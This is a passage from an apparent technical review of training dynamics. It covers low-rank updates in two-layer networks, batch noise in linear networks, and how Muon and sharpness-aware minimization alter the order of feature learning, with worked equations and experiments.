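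Their theorem covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation function φ, whitened inputs and fixed output weights W₂. The input weights W₁ start as a small multiple of a matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. If the network has d input coordinates and K outputs, W₁ hardly changes along a fixed set of d − 2K input directions. For example, with 32 input coordinates and 4 outputs, training changes W₁ mainly along 8 of the 32 directions.

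The reason is that W₂ has only K rows. If X and Y contain the training inputs and targets, one example per column, the gradient for W₁ at the start is approximately

−φ′(0) W₂ᵀYXᵀ,

which has rank at most K. The main directions of the gradient turn as training continues, but the gradient shrinks at the same time, so little movement accumulates outside the original subspace. Xu and colleagues assume that the gradient shrinks in this way and check it experimentally; they do not prove it.

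The smooth activation matters because its slope is nearly the same for every neuron and input when the weights are small. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1 however small the weights are, and this mix of slopes can raise the rank of the gradient. In the experiments, the weights of ReLU networks moved noticeably more outside the small subspace than those of networks with smooth activations. The low-rank pattern also held approximately in deeper networks with smooth activations, and when training used momentum or Adam.

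Song's experiments are consistent with this result because they concern a different subspace. The dominant subspace comes from the curvature at the current weights, and most of the gradient in it can cancel from step to step. The subspace in Xu and colleagues' theorem comes from the first gradient and the starting weights, and it contains most of the change in W₁ during training.

A direction in the dominant subspace is a combination of changes to weights throughout the network, whereas a layer's activations have one dimension per neuron. Even a low-rank change to W₁ does not determine the dimension of the representation. Suppose W₁ starts as the 10 by 10 identity matrix, and training increases one diagonal entry from 1 to 2. The update has rank one, but the hidden layer still uses all ten directions, and the principal angles between its early and late subspaces are all zero. If W₁ had started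 at zero, a rank-one update would leave a representation with only one direction. Claims about representations therefore require measurements of the activations.

### Noise, Muon and sharpness-aware minimization

In fully connected linear networks, the noise of small batches doesn't change the order in which modes are learned, but it does slow their learning, as Corlouer and colleagues found in a six-layer network. If the labels have no noise, the batch noise along a mode disappears once the network has learned that mode, so the modes settle at the same strengths as under gradient flow. With noisy labels, the strengths keep fluctuating around their final values.

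Their equation adds random noise to gradient flow and reduces to plain gradient flow with full batches, so it doesn't describe the edge of stability. The architecture also matters. Corlouer and colleagues cite a proof that noise makes diagonal linear networks favor solutions that use fewer inputs.

Muon changes the order itself, as the two-mode example showed earlier. *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Each training image contained one bright pixel whose position revealed the label. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier than the one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer. On images where the two cues disagreed, the final SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. With a brighter pixel,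 however, the SGD network favored the pixel, and the Muon network did better on images without it.

A second experiment used seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output with a shared hidden layer. The network saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training, although the same rule applied to all 49. Both SGD and the idealized Muon fitted the training data, but only the network trained with SGD gave the right answers on the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about four, which matches the dimension of the task, while the idealized Muon produced a much higher effective rank. This is fairly strong evidence that the optimizer can affect the final representation as well as the order of learning, though only in a small linear network.

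At each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Song and colleagues found the same misleading alignment with this method, but their finding doesn't show whether the method changes the order in which the network learns features.

The two-mode linear network shows that it can. Let xᵢ be the length of the pair of weights that make up mode i, let σᵢ be the mode's singular value, and let N be the length of the whole gradient. Near zero, for small steps, the method gives

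dxᵢ/dt = σᵢxᵢ(1 − ρσᵢ/N).

The correction is larger for the strong mode. If both modes start at strength 0.001, N is 0.141. The strong mode (σ = 3) shrinks at first if ρ exceeds 0.047, whereas the weak mode (σ = 1) grows as long as ρ is below 0.141. Plain gradient flow learns the strong mode first, but in a numerical solution with ρ = 0.055, the weak mode reaches half strength at about time 5.5, while the strong mode is still below its starting strength.

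The reversal depends on ρ and on the starting weights. Both modes grow from the start when ρ is below 0.047, and both initially shrink when ρ is above 0.141. A two-mode calculation can't show how often the reversal happens in practical networks. One way to find out would be to repeat the digit-and-pixel experiment with several values of ρ and record when the network begins to use each feature.
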